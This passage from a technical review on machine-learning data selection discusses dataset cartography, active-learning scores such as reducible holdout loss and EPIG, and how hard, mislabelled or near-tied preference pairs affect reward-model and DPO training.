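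Much of ANLI is no longer impossible for newer models, which can do the arithmetic on a birth date, for example. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested open models on ANLI's third round, with a few worked examples in the prompt and no further training. The three largest, with 14 to 30 billion parameters, scored between 64 and 67 on macro-F1, an average over the three labels of a score that combines precision and recall. The remaining difficulty on MNLI is ambiguity, because even a stronger model has no way to learn a label on which people disagree. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's wrong answers and found some ambiguity in every one.

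### When the hardest data is the best data

If many hard-to-learn items are useless because their labels are wrong, such items should be more valuable in data without wrong labels. *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (İnce, Zeraati and colleagues, 2023) studies compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. It uses two datasets generated by computer programs, which avoids annotators' mistakes. Models must turn questions into database queries in CFQ and sentences into logical formulas in COGS. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on different thirds of each dataset and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

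| Training data | CFQ accuracy (%) | COGS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 38.7 | 42.5 |
| Random third | 34.0 | 18.7 |
| Easy-to-learn third | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| Ambiguous third | 17.7 | 3.3 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 36.6 | 53.5 |

Training on the hard-to-learn third gave better results than training on a random third on both datasets, and better results than training on the full data on COGS. Training on the hard-to-learn half gave better results than the full data on both. As on WinoGrande, the hard-to-learn third is a broad group that includes items the model learned late. Even the hardest items in these datasets follow the same rules as the rest, so learning one probably helps with others.

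The distinction between hard and impossible examples is sharper in reinforcement learning. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) uses GRPO, a method in which a language model answers the same question several times and learns from the differences in reward between its answers. If the answers are all wrong or all right, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. On grade-school mathematics, training Qwen3-14B on the 10% of questions it failed most often raised accuracy by 39.4 points, compared with 34.9 for a random 10% and 8.3 for the easiest 10%. The hardest questions worked well because the model still solved them occasionally. However, the researchers needed the correct answers to measure how often the model failed.

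### Other tests of the outlier explanation

Vulnerability detection, the task of deciding whether a piece of code has a security flaw, provides one of the few tests that compare removing hard-to-learn items with removing random ones. In *Smart Cuts*, Lan, Menzies and Xu (2025) trained CodeBERT, a language model for code, on half of a dataset called Big-Vul and used a map to find 207 hard-to-learn items. Removing them raised the F1 score from 0.485 to 0.588. Removing 207 random items raised it to 0.536, so about half of the improvement did not depend on which items they removed. The VQA and text experiments could contain a similar effect.

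In the other half of the data, the researchers let an acquisition function propose 125 items per round and discarded the 25 most similar to the 207. With an uncertainty score called DeepGini, this filtering raised the average F1 score by 8% over ordinary selection. But ordinary DeepGini was already about 49% better than random choice, so similar items cannot have harmed it much. Four of eight further comparisons with ordinary selection, on other models and datasets, showed no statistically significant difference.

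Constructed examples show that the mechanism is possible. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) includes an artificial dataset called Honeypot, designed to make methods that focus on the decision boundary fail, and least confidence, entropy and BALD all did poorly on it. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) proves a related result for a problem where some items have coin-flip labels. A learner that queries whatever it is uncertain about, and cannot abstain, will query every such item it meets. After $B$ labels, its expected excess error is at least proportional to $1/B$. Neither result shows how often this happens in natural data.

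Some failures need a different explanation. *Uncertainty for Active Learning on Graphs* (2024) tested selection on networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another. No uncertainty estimate beat random choice, but nearly all the methods that don't rely on uncertainty failed too. In the text experiment, discriminative active learning selected fewer hard and impossible items than the uncertainty methods but still didn't consistently beat random choice, so a preference for unlearnable items cannot explain its failure.

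## Estimating learnability before paying for labels

A dataset map shows which items a model failed to learn, but only after people have labelled them. Choosing which labels to buy requires an estimate of learnability that doesn't depend on those labels. Three methods are meant to estimate what a model could still learn, each using different information.

| Method | What it needs | What it chooses |
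|---|---|---|
| Reducible holdout loss | The label of every candidate, and a separate labelled set | Items to train on |
| Cartography Active Learning | Labels for a seed set | Items to label |
| Expected predictive information gain | A model trained on the labels so far, and unlabelled examples of the inputs it will face | Items to label |

### Reducible holdout loss

Reducible holdout loss compares the model in training with a second model trained only on a holdout set, which is labelled data kept out of the main training. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, define it for an item $x$ with label $y$ as

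$$\text{RHO}(x,y) = L[y \mid x; \mathcal{D}_t] - L[y \mid x; \mathcal{D}_{\text{ho}}]$$

where $L$ is the loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the data the main model has trained on so far and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ho}}$ is the holdout set. The first term is high if the main model predicts the label badly. The second is high if a model that has trained on similar data, but not on this item, predicts it badly too. The table works through three items, with losses in bits.

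| Item | Main model's probability of the label | Holdout model's probability | Main loss | Holdout loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant (already learned) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.15 | −0.08 |
| Noisy (wrong label) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 4.32 | 4.06 | 0.26 |
| Useful | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.32 | 0.32 | 2.00 |

Choosing by the main model's loss alone would pick the noisy item, and choosing by low holdout loss alone would pick the redundant one. Subtracting the holdout loss from the main model's loss picks the useful item. A question about the word on the black car would score low even with a correct label if the holdout model, like the main model, cannot read.

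The formula comes from a more direct goal, finding the item that would most improve predictions on the holdout set. Measuring that improvement directly would mean training on each candidate in turn. But by Bayes' rule, learning $y$ raises the log-probability of the holdout labels by exactly as much as learning the holdout labels raises the log-probability of $y$. Computing the second increase requires only the predictions of two models. Strictly, the second model should also train on $\mathcal{D}_t$, but Mindermann and colleagues leave this out to compute the holdout losses just once, before the main training starts.

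In most of their experiments, each training step scored 320 random items and trained on the best 32. The main test was Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing images with unreliable labels taken from the web. An image-recognition network trained this way needed 2 epochs to match the best accuracy that random choice reached in 50, and its final accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for random choice. The holdout model was smaller and only 62% accurate. The gains extended to text, where ALBERT, a small language model, reached 80% on the grammar dataset CoLA, compared with 76% for random choice. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (Sujit, Nath and colleagues, 2022) adapted the score to reinforcement learning by using a lagging copy of the network instead of a holdout model.

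A filter for unlearnable items needs to be combined with a score that skips what the model already knows. In their 2021 workshop paper, Mindermann and colleagues also tried choosing the items with the lowest holdout loss. This excluded most of the mislabelled images but did not raise accuracy above random choice, because it kept many items that the model had already learned. In the 2022 paper, the same rule had a lower final accuracy than random choice on every dataset, and its accuracy on Clothing-1M was 48%. The removal test on VQA combined a filter with uncertainty sampling, which skips most easy items.

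Rare but learnable items can also score low. The holdout set contains few examples like them, so the holdout model predicts them badly. When Mindermann and colleagues made 80 of 100 image classes rare, their method chose somewhat fewer images from those classes than random selection did.

Reducible holdout loss cannot help choose which labels to buy, because both of its terms depend on the candidate's label. The holdout set also needs labels, and for Clothing-1M it was a tenth of the data, or about 100,000 images. The method saves training time when labels are plentiful. Validation loss also depends on labels, so a high value can help filter preference pairs only after someone has labelled them.

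Selecting examples by their known labels can also distort the training data. Mussati, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Oriented Subsampling from Data Streams*, point out that choosing input-label pairs changes the mix of labels for each input, while choosing inputs alone does not. Suppose people answer "yes" to a question 60% of the time, the holdout model has learned this, and the main model still gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Each "yes" label then scores 0.26 bits and each "no" label −0.32, so the selector takes only the "yes" labels. Reducible holdout loss partly corrects this distortion, because "no" scores higher than "yes" once the main model's probability of "yes" passes 0.6.

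### Cartography Active Learning

A seed set is small enough to map, and a classifier can then guess where unlabelled items would fall. Zhang and Plank (2021), in *Cartography Active Learning*, do this in each round of the labelling loop:

1. They train the main model on the labelled items and record each item's correctness, the fraction of epochs in which the model predicts its label.
2. They divide the labelled items into those with a correctness of 0.2 or less and those above it.
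3. They train a second, smaller classifier to tell the two groups apart from the main model's internal features.
4. They apply this classifier to the pool and pick the 50 items whose predicted probability of belonging to the higher group is closest to 0.5.

The last step aims to select items near the border between the hard-to-learn and ambiguous regions. Items that the classifier confidently assigns to the lower group may be unlearnable, and many of those it confidently assigns to the higher group are probably easy.

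Zhang and Plank tested the method on AG News, a set of 120,000 news articles on four topics, and TREC, a set of 5,452 questions of six types. They started with 1,000 labels on AG News and 500 on TREC, then added 1,500 to each over 30 rounds. On AG News, the method reached 81.1% accuracy with about 2% of the data, compared with 82.0% for the full dataset. On TREC, it reached 72.4%, compared with 63.4% for the full dataset. The TREC gap might mean that many of its items harm training, or that the small network trained poorly on the full set.

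Zhang and Plank's method beat random choice on both datasets, but so did least confidence, entropy and BALD. Because uncertainty sampling was already working, these results do not show that the method would help where uncertainty sampling fails. In the early rounds, least confidence chose items with low true-label confidence and low variability, while Zhang and Plank's method chose more variable ones.

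A small seed set gives a poor map. The second classifier performed at about chance level until the fifth or sixth round, so any advantage in the first few rounds cannot have come from recognising regions of the map. Its accuracy later rose to 65–75% on AG News and about 85% on TREC. The cutoff of 0.2 was chosen by comparing final accuracies across several cutoffs, and the others gave between 67.6% and 70.6% on TREC. A team on a real project can run its labelling only once, so it would have to guess the cutoff.

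Even an accurate map of the seed set can be a poor guide to learnability, because it describes a model trained on a few hundred items. If the seed set contains three questions about grandfather clocks, the model may fail on all three, even though thirty would have been enough for it to learn from. The second classifier would then steer the selector away from clocks, just as it would from questions the model can never learn. A network can also memorise a small seed set and predict the labels of unlearnable items correctly in most epochs, which makes those items look learnable.

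Karamcheti and colleagues suggested a similar method in the same year but did not test it. Their method would use a classifier to separate the upper half of the map from the hard-to-learn region, and would build a new map after every round.

### Expected predictive information gain

Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) scores an item by how much its label would be expected to reduce uncertainty about other inputs. These target inputs represent what the model will face in use, and they need no labels. The physicist David MacKay proposed the quantity in 1992. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning*, applied it to neural networks, and Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it more widely. For a candidate $x$ with unknown label $y$, and a random target input $x_*$ with label $y_*$,

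$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\Big[H[p(y_* \mid x_*)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[p(y_* \mid x_*, x, y)]\Big]$$

The first entropy is the model's current uncertainty about the target. The second is its uncertainty after learning the candidate's label, averaged over the possible labels and weighted by the model's predicted probability for each.

Roy and McCallum's earlier method had a similar aim but retrained the model for every candidate and every possible label. EPIG avoids retraining by using several versions of the model, such as dropout passes, and giving more weight to the versions that predicted the candidate's label. The table shows the probability that each of four equally weighted versions gives to the first of two labels.

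| Version | Obscure outlier | Ordinary candidate | Target input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both candidates have a BALD score of 0.53 bits because the versions disagree equally about each. If the annotator gives the outlier the first label, versions 1 and 2 become more likely, but they disagree about the target, so the prediction for the target stays at 0.5. The outlier's EPIG is 0. The same label for the ordinary candidate makes versions 1 and 3 more likely. These agree about the target, so the prediction for the target moves to 0.82. The ordinary candidate's EPIG is 0.32 bits.

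Density weighting also penalises obscure items, but it relies on how similar an item looks to the rest of the pool. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that an unusual item's label can still be informative if the item shares important features with the target inputs.

On a simulated two-class problem with a pool of 100,000 items and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did much worse than random choice, while EPIG did well. BALD also got worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more extreme items for it to pick. In another test, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers, so 80% of it was irrelevant. EPIG's advantage over BALD was larger here than on the two pools that contained only relevant digits. EPIG kept most of this advantage when the target inputs came from the mixed pool.

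### Why EPIG can still choose unlearnable items

Bickford Smith and colleagues cite the VQA experiments as further evidence against BALD, but the unlearnable questions in VQA were relevant to the test set, which came from the same source and included many of the same kinds of questions. A label on one question about written words would be valuable if it helped the model answer others. EPIG has to estimate that benefit from the model's own predictions.

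Suppose the ten dropout passes from the earlier example, none of which can read, confidently predict ten different words for each car. Given any one of those answers for the black car, the calculation relies on a single pass, so uncertainty about the other cars falls from 3.3 bits to 0. If 27% of the target inputs are questions like these, the EPIG score is at least 0.9 bits, almost three times that of the ordinary candidate in the table.

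With many more passes, this score would fall towards 0 if the guesses on different cars are unrelated, but would stay high if each pass tends to make the same guess, such as "taxi", for every car. EPIG measures an expected fall in uncertainty, and a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate.

How well EPIG works therefore depends heavily on the type of model. Mussati and colleagues used EPIG to choose 100 images from a stream of handwritten digits and another of everyday objects. In both cases, a pretrained network turned the images into features and a second model made the predictions. EPIG beat random choice when the second model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, but did worse than random choice when it was a dropout network. Mussati and colleagues explain that a model can classify accurately and still estimate poorly how its predictions on different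 inputs are related.

*When, Where, How* (2026) uses a frozen model pretrained on tabular data instead of dropout. The model takes labelled examples as part of its input, so adding a candidate with each possible label shows directly how the predictions would change. The score is 0 exactly when no possible label would change the prediction for any target input. This rules out labels that would have no effect, but not those that would make the predictions worse.

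EPIG also takes more computation than BALD. With 100 passes and 100 target inputs, it combines 10,000 pairs of predictions for each candidate, while BALD needs 100 predictions. Scoring whole batches is harder still, so Kirsch and colleagues proposed a variant, JEPIG, which trains a second model on the first model's predictions for the target inputs and subtracts the second model's BALD score from the first's. Disagreement that remains after this training probably has little to do with the targets, and the subtraction removes it.

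### Abstention classifiers and skip labels

Karamcheti and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier to recognise unsuitable inputs from examples, then using it to adjust the uncertainty scores. One simple adjustment would be to multiply each item's entropy by the estimated probability that the model can learn it. The question about the black car, with 4.3 bits of entropy and a probability of 0.1, would score 0.43. A question with 1 bit and a probability of 0.9 would rank higher, at 0.9.

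Such a classifier could help even if it made many mistakes. In the earlier example, 27% of the pool and 80% of the selector's choices were unlearnable, so each useful label it chose had to be worth 3.65 useful random ones for the selector to match random selection. Suppose a filter correctly classifies 70% of the learnable items and 70% of the unlearnable ones, which is similar to the accuracy Zhang and Plank report for their classifier on AG News. Out of 100 choices, it would keep 24 unlearnable items and 14 learnable ones. The unlearnable share would fall to 63% and the break-even value to about 2.

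This calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are spread evenly. But a classifier tends to treat similar items alike, so it might reject every grandfather clock and keep every street sign. The classifier also needs examples of unlearnable items to train on, which a new project does not have.

Annotators could supply some of these examples by marking items as unanswerable. They would probably skip "What is on the shelf?" if the shelf holds several objects, and they would skip any question about a photograph too blurred to make out. They would not skip a question about the word on the black car, because they can read it. A plain skip button would therefore identify questions with missing information or disputed answers, but not questions that require an ability the model lacks. Annotators could instead tag questions that require reading text, but someone would first have to know that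 the model cannot read, and the tags would become outdated when a better model replaced it.

A skipped item still takes the annotator's time, and its effect on later choices depends on how the model uses it:

- If the project simply discards it, the model learns nothing from it and may stay uncertain about similar items, so the selector keeps sending them.
- If "skip" becomes an extra label, the model can learn to predict it confidently for similar items, and their uncertainty falls. In the test with 1s and 7s, Bickford Smith and colleagues labelled all other digits "neither" in this way.
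- If the model instead learns to spread its probability evenly over all the answers, entropy sampling gets worse. With VQA-2's 3,130 answers, an even spread has an entropy of 11.6 bits, the highest possible. The BALD score, however, falls to 0 once all the passes predict the same even spread.

Kirsch and colleagues used a pool that mixed handwritten digits with pictures of clothing, where only one of the two kinds appeared in the test set. They tested both discarding the irrelevant images and giving them evenly spread labels. JEPIG was more accurate than BALD in every combination and selected fewer irrelevant images in all but one. However, unlearnable VQA questions are harder for an annotator to spot than clothing among digits, because they look like ordinary questions.

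### Results on language models

In recent work on language models, the clearest gains over random selection come from the tests on mathematics and medical questions described earlier. The methods used in both tests needed the correct answers to decide which questions were worth training on.

*FisherSFT* (2025) selects a fixed number of fine-tuning examples by how much information they provide about a language model's parameters. It reports lower prediction errors and better generated text than the methods it was compared with, including random selection. In one sample of Shakespeare-style text, the model trained on randomly selected examples kept repeating the phrase "My life, which never". Like BALD, its selection score rewards information about the parameters, whether or not that information improves the predictions that matter.

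For preference data, Oh and colleagues found that their selector had little or no benefit over random choice in online DPO, where the model generates new outputs for comparison as it trains. The selector chose prompts by entropy, then filtered pairs of outputs by the gap between their reward scores. Oh and colleagues suggest that random choice left little to improve because the models had already learned a great deal in pretraining and their own outputs provided plenty of useful comparisons. They do not attribute the result to unlearnable pairs. They tested only this strategy, on two datasets and with models of up to seven billion parameters.

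## Comparisons that reward models fail to learn

A preference pair can be unlearnable for much the same reasons as a visual question. The annotator may have marked the wrong output, the two outputs may be almost equally good, people may want different things from an answer, or one output may be better in a way the reward model cannot detect. All of these pairs are ordinary, readable text, unlike gibberish or outputs written to fool a reward model, which cause different problems.

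### Four kinds of difficult pair

Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a large public dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies, contains many near-ties. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes one in which a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for.

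*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a difference between two outputs that may be too subtle for a small model. The prompt asks for the sum of two long numbers, and only the preferred output has the right total. A reward model that cannot add such numbers has to guess which output is preferred from something else, such as the format.

| Kind of pair | What a trained reward model is likely to predict | Does uncertainty sampling favour it? |
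|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | A probability close to 0.5 | Yes |
| Wrong label | A clear preference for the output marked as worse | No, because the model is confident |
| Disputed values | A probability close to the share of people on each side | Yes, if opinion is evenly split |
| Difference too subtle for the model | A probability close to 0.5, or a confident guess from a cue such as length | Only if the model does not guess confidently |

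Uncertainty sampling does not distinguish a near-tie from a difference the model has failed to learn. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to the two replies about running has little left to learn about them, so a label adds almost nothing. The same probability is a mistake for the two sums, but labels will correct it only if the model can learn to add.

Unlike questions about written words, near-ties do not necessarily share a subject. A selector that uses only score gaps still treats them alike. Labeling one near-tie does not widen the score gap on the next, so the selector can keep choosing near-ties in batch after batch.

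It is hard to tell how common near-ties are. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among annotators at OpenAI. Two different pools could produce 73%. In one, annotators split evenly on 54% of the pairs and all agree on the rest. In the other, they split 84 to 16 on every pair, so there are no near-ties. Only the first pool has a large group of pairs that an uncertainty-based selector could waste labels on.

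### Active selection against random choice

Gleave and Irving tested active selection on 92,858 comparisons between automatically written summaries of Reddit posts. Their reward model had 417 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For each label, the method drew 16 pairs at random and kept the one with the highest score, until it had 4,096 labels. They tried three scores:

- Uncertainty sampling kept the pair with a predicted probability closest to 0.5.
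- The variance rule kept the pair on which the members of an ensemble disagreed most.
- Thompson sampling picked one ensemble member at random and kept the pair to which that member gave the highest reward.

None of them significantly beat random choice over five training runs. Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because label noise varied greatly from pair to pair and the selector favored the noisiest ones. Choosing from only 16 candidates does little to prevent this. If 27% of the pool were near-ties, more than 99% of the draws would contain at least one.

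Selecting by variance should have avoided near-ties, but the ensemble's members were probably too similar for their disagreement to guide selection well. Thompson sampling selects for high rewards, which helps find good summaries but does not directly target informative comparisons. Gleave and Irving also consider the simpler possibility that all the pairs were about equally informative, in which case no selector could have outperformed the others.

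The reward model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so it was right about half the time on pairs to which it gave 0.5. Near-ties would produce this result, but so would pairs with a clear winner that the model could not identify. Calibration therefore does not show which kind of pair the selector was choosing.

The online DPO experiment of Oh and colleagues does not fit the outlier explanation well, because their selector kept the pairs with the largest reward gaps, not near-ties. The first step, choosing prompts by entropy, could still favour troublesome prompts. An open-ended request has many acceptable answers, so a model can have high entropy on it even when it has all the knowledge it needs. The entropy estimate also sums over an output's tokens without dividing by its length, which favours prompts that call for long answers.

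With a strong reward model as the judge, the trained models beat their starting versions in roughly 50% to 60% of comparisons, with either active or random selection. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, active selection did worse for Qwen3-1.7B. Oh and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain from active selection to strong pretraining and rich candidate pools.

Active selection did help preserve the general abilities of Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. When the model trained on harmlessness comparisons with random selection, some runs collapsed, and its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 points with two of the judges. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The two methods differed much less for stronger models.

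Unlike the VQA and text experiments, neither comparison with random choice sorts the selected pairs by kind. The failures are consistent with a surplus of unlearnable pairs but do not show that there was one.

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, reports a small gain from selecting by entropy when training models on preference pairs made from their own solutions to reasoning problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, entropy selection beat random selection in all four rounds for one base model, finishing at 36.6% accuracy against 34.6% for random selection. Mathematics problems have correct answers, so the preferences don't depend on disputed values, and a pair with one right and one wrong answer is not a near-tie.

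### Do the hardest pairs do harm?

Gao and colleagues measured a pair's difficulty by whether a model could learn it from other pairs. For each pair held out of training, they first recorded the learned step, the point in training after which the preferred output's DPO reward stayed more than 0.4 above the other output's. Across 40 runs with four models and different training subsets, the models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order.

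Finding the learned step requires testing the model after every update, so they used a cheaper measure for whole datasets:

1. They split the data in half at random and trained a reference model on each half with DPO.
2. Each reference model calculated the loss on the half it had not trained on.
3. They repeated this with two more random splits and averaged the three losses for each pair.

This validation loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward of the preferred output minus the reward of the rejected one. The table gives it in bits. The last column, $\sigma(-\Delta)$, is the weight that DPO training gives to the pair, up to a constant factor.

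| Reward gap $\Delta$ | Probability of the stored label | Loss | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| −2.2 | 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 0.9 |

The hardest pairs by this measure are those that the reference models rank backwards, so a high loss does not mean the two responses are nearly tied. The gap between the two responses' scores also hardly tracked the loss, whether the scores came from a separate reward model or from GPT-4, and the gaps for easy, medium and hard pairs overlapped heavily.

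Gao and colleagues trained four models of seven to nine billion parameters on two datasets. When they presented the pairs from easiest to hardest, performance rose and then fell once training reached the difficult ones. Training on only the easiest 50% or 60% worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs.

Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the easy pairs and trains on them in order of difficulty. It kept half of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons with AI-generated ratings. With a correction for length, a judge preferred Mistral-7B's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 27.1% of the time, up from 15.1% with ordinary DPO. For Llama-3-8B, the share rose from 18.2% to 24.9%.

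To test whether wrong labels were to blame, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in Argilla, the smaller dataset. Performance did not recover, so they concluded that label noise is not the main cause. The test can't rule out label noise as a partial cause, because unless the reference models disagreed with the labels on at least 40% of pairs, the flip also reversed labels that the models agreed with. Individual examples suggest a mixture of causes. Three pairs near the 60% mark had correct labels but required arithmetic, logical inference or translation from Japanese into Filipino. At least two of the three hardest pairs appeared to be mislabelled.

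Model size provides better evidence that reward models fail to learn some comparisons because they lack a capability. With Qwen-2.5 models, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. These figures are approximate because they are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model. A label that is wrong for a small model is also wrong for a large one. Unless larger models tolerate wrong labels better, such labels make up at most the hardest 19% of the data, and another 17% harms the smallest model for some other reason.

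Discarding hard pairs can lower a model's accuracy on math problems. After Selective DPO with half the data, Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was 14.5%, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Keeping 60% of the data raised it to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the loss of mathematical examples, which are common among the hard pairs. A pair that makes a model worse at conversation may still make it better at math.

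### Why the hardest tenth can also be the best tenth

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend nearly the opposite in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They ranked pairs by the same kind of reward gap and kept the 10% with the smallest values. The gap is signed, so a pair with a gap of −2.2 ranks ahead of an exact tie. They trained a two-billion-parameter reward model on the selected pairs and measured its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two outputs.

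| Dataset | Smallest-gap 10% (%) | Random 10% (%) | All pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

The selected tenth beat the random tenth on all four datasets. It also did better when Qi and colleagues used the pairs for DPO, by about one point of length-corrected win rate each time. They give no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise. On reasoning questions alone, the selected tenth did worse than the random tenth for three of the four datasets. With RLHFlow, for example, it scored 69.9%, against 75.6% for the random tenth.

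Qi and colleagues argue that a pair's weight in training is greatest when the gap is 0, provided that the gap is never negative. As the previous table shows, the weight keeps rising below 0. Their argument therefore does not cover pairs with negative gaps, which their ranking puts first even though they call such gaps undesirable because they suggest a reversed preference.

The loss falls steadily as the gap rises, so the two measures would rank pairs identically if they were computed with the same model, but the experiments differ in almost every other way.

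| | Selective DPO | Smallest-gap selection |
|---|---|---|
| Model that ranks the pairs | The target model, after training on the other half of the data | A separate 8-billion-parameter model that has already learned human preferences |
| Pairs kept | Easiest 50% or 60% | Hardest 10% |
| Main comparison | Training on all pairs | A random 10% and all pairs |
| Main test | Quality of written answers | Reward-model accuracy and quality of written answers |

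The choice of ranking model matters because a pair can be easy for one model and hard for another. Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained less from a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking than from its own. Qi and colleagues found little difference between three ranking models from different families, but all three had already been trained on preferences. Such models may rank fewer correctly labelled pairs backwards, so the pairs to which they assign the smallest gaps may include fewer that are simply too hard for the target model.

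The size of the selection matters too. Training on a hard tenth of the data can give better results than training on a random tenth, even if adding the whole hard half to the easy half does harm. Gao and colleagues also report that keeping too few easy pairs gives poor results, because the model then trains only on the simplest ones.

Qi and colleagues compared their method with one they attribute to Gao's group, and theirs performed better. However, they describe that method as choosing pairs with large margins and low reward-model uncertainty, while Selective DPO uses only the validation loss. The comparison may therefore be weak evidence about Selective DPO.

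The two studies agree about the hardest comparisons. When Qi and colleagues kept only the hardest 5% of SHP, a set of preferences between Reddit answers, accuracy fell to 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the hardest 10%. That 5% is still about 19,000 pairs, so a shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Wrong labels would explain both the drop and the examples from Gao's group. The studies still disagree somewhat about less extreme comparisons, especially on UltraFeedback, which both used. Ranking UltraFeedback with both kinds of model and training the same target model on each selection would show how much the ranking model matters.

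Both rankings need the label. Before labelling, only the size of the gap is known. Selecting pairs with small absolute gaps would favour near-ties and miss the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order by a large gap.

### Ten reward models in place of a training history

Wang and colleagues measured something similar to the coordinates of a dataset map. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected output's score from the preferred output's, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of this preference strength across the ten models.

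| What the user asks for | Mean strength | Standard deviation | Probability of the stored label at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| Help with a running routine | 0.003 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Advice on studying for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

The mean corresponds to true-label confidence. The standard deviation is closer to ensemble disagreement than to variability, so it cannot show whether a model learned a pair early, late or not at all.

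The measure still helps to place near-ties on an ordinary dataset map. If a model gave the running pair a probability of about 0.5 in every epoch, the pair would have a true-label confidence of about 0.5 and a variability close to 0. It would lie halfway up the left edge of the map, outside both the hard-to-learn region at the bottom and the ambiguous region on the right. Someone who searched only the hard-to-learn region for wasted labels would miss it.

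About 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs had a mean preference strength below 0, so the models on average still scored the rejected response higher after training on those pairs. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. Its labels matched the existing ones for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of those near 0 and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, but the low match rate in the last group is strong evidence that many of the lowest-ranked labels are wrong or at least unusual.

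They also split the training data into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each:

- The two lowest tenths produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set.
- The next two produced models with an accuracy of about 50%.
- The other six produced useful models, though the highest tenth alone was not the best.

The second result is the clearest evidence that ordinary preference data contains useless comparisons. When a model trained on one tenth of the data at a time, it learned essentially nothing from the fifth of the pairs with a strength near 0.

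Flipping the labels of the lowest 20% of pairs turned them into useful training data, partly because of how the researchers chose the pairs. Even if every wrong label were a random mistake, training a new model on pairs whose labels contradict ten reward models would teach it the reverse of what those ten had learned, and flipping the labels would teach it what they had learned. The result does confirm that the ten models' joint judgement was better than the stored labels on these pairs.

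The success of flipping 20% of the HH-RLHF labels need not contradict the failure of flipping the hardest 40% in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. About 25% of HH-RLHF comparisons had a negative mean, which indicates that the models disagreed with the label on average, so flipping 20% reversed only labels of this kind. The Argilla data that Gao and colleagues used was also better curated, and probably had fewer wrong labels to correct.

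A negative mean can also occur when annotators disagree about what makes a good reply. Suppose a quarter of them prefer cautious replies and the rest prefer more helpful ones. On pairs where the two conflict, the models will learn the majority's preference, and the minority's labels will look like errors. Flipping those labels would improve accuracy on a validation set with the same mix of annotators, but it would also remove a real difference of opinion from the data.

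### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

Reward models can learn from data with many random errors. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Performance held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, most combinations of model and dataset kept 90% to 95% of their best accuracy, though the lowest kept 79%.

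These percentages make the tolerance look greater than it is. Guessing is right half the time, so a model whose best accuracy was 70% would still keep 71% of that accuracy if it learned nothing. Keeping 90% would mean an accuracy of 63%, so the model would lose 7 of the 20 points by which it beat guessing.

There is a simple reason why accuracy survives. If people prefer an output with probability $q$ and a share $p$ of the labels is flipped at random, the probability that it carries the winning label becomes

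$$q' = p + (1-2p)\,q$$

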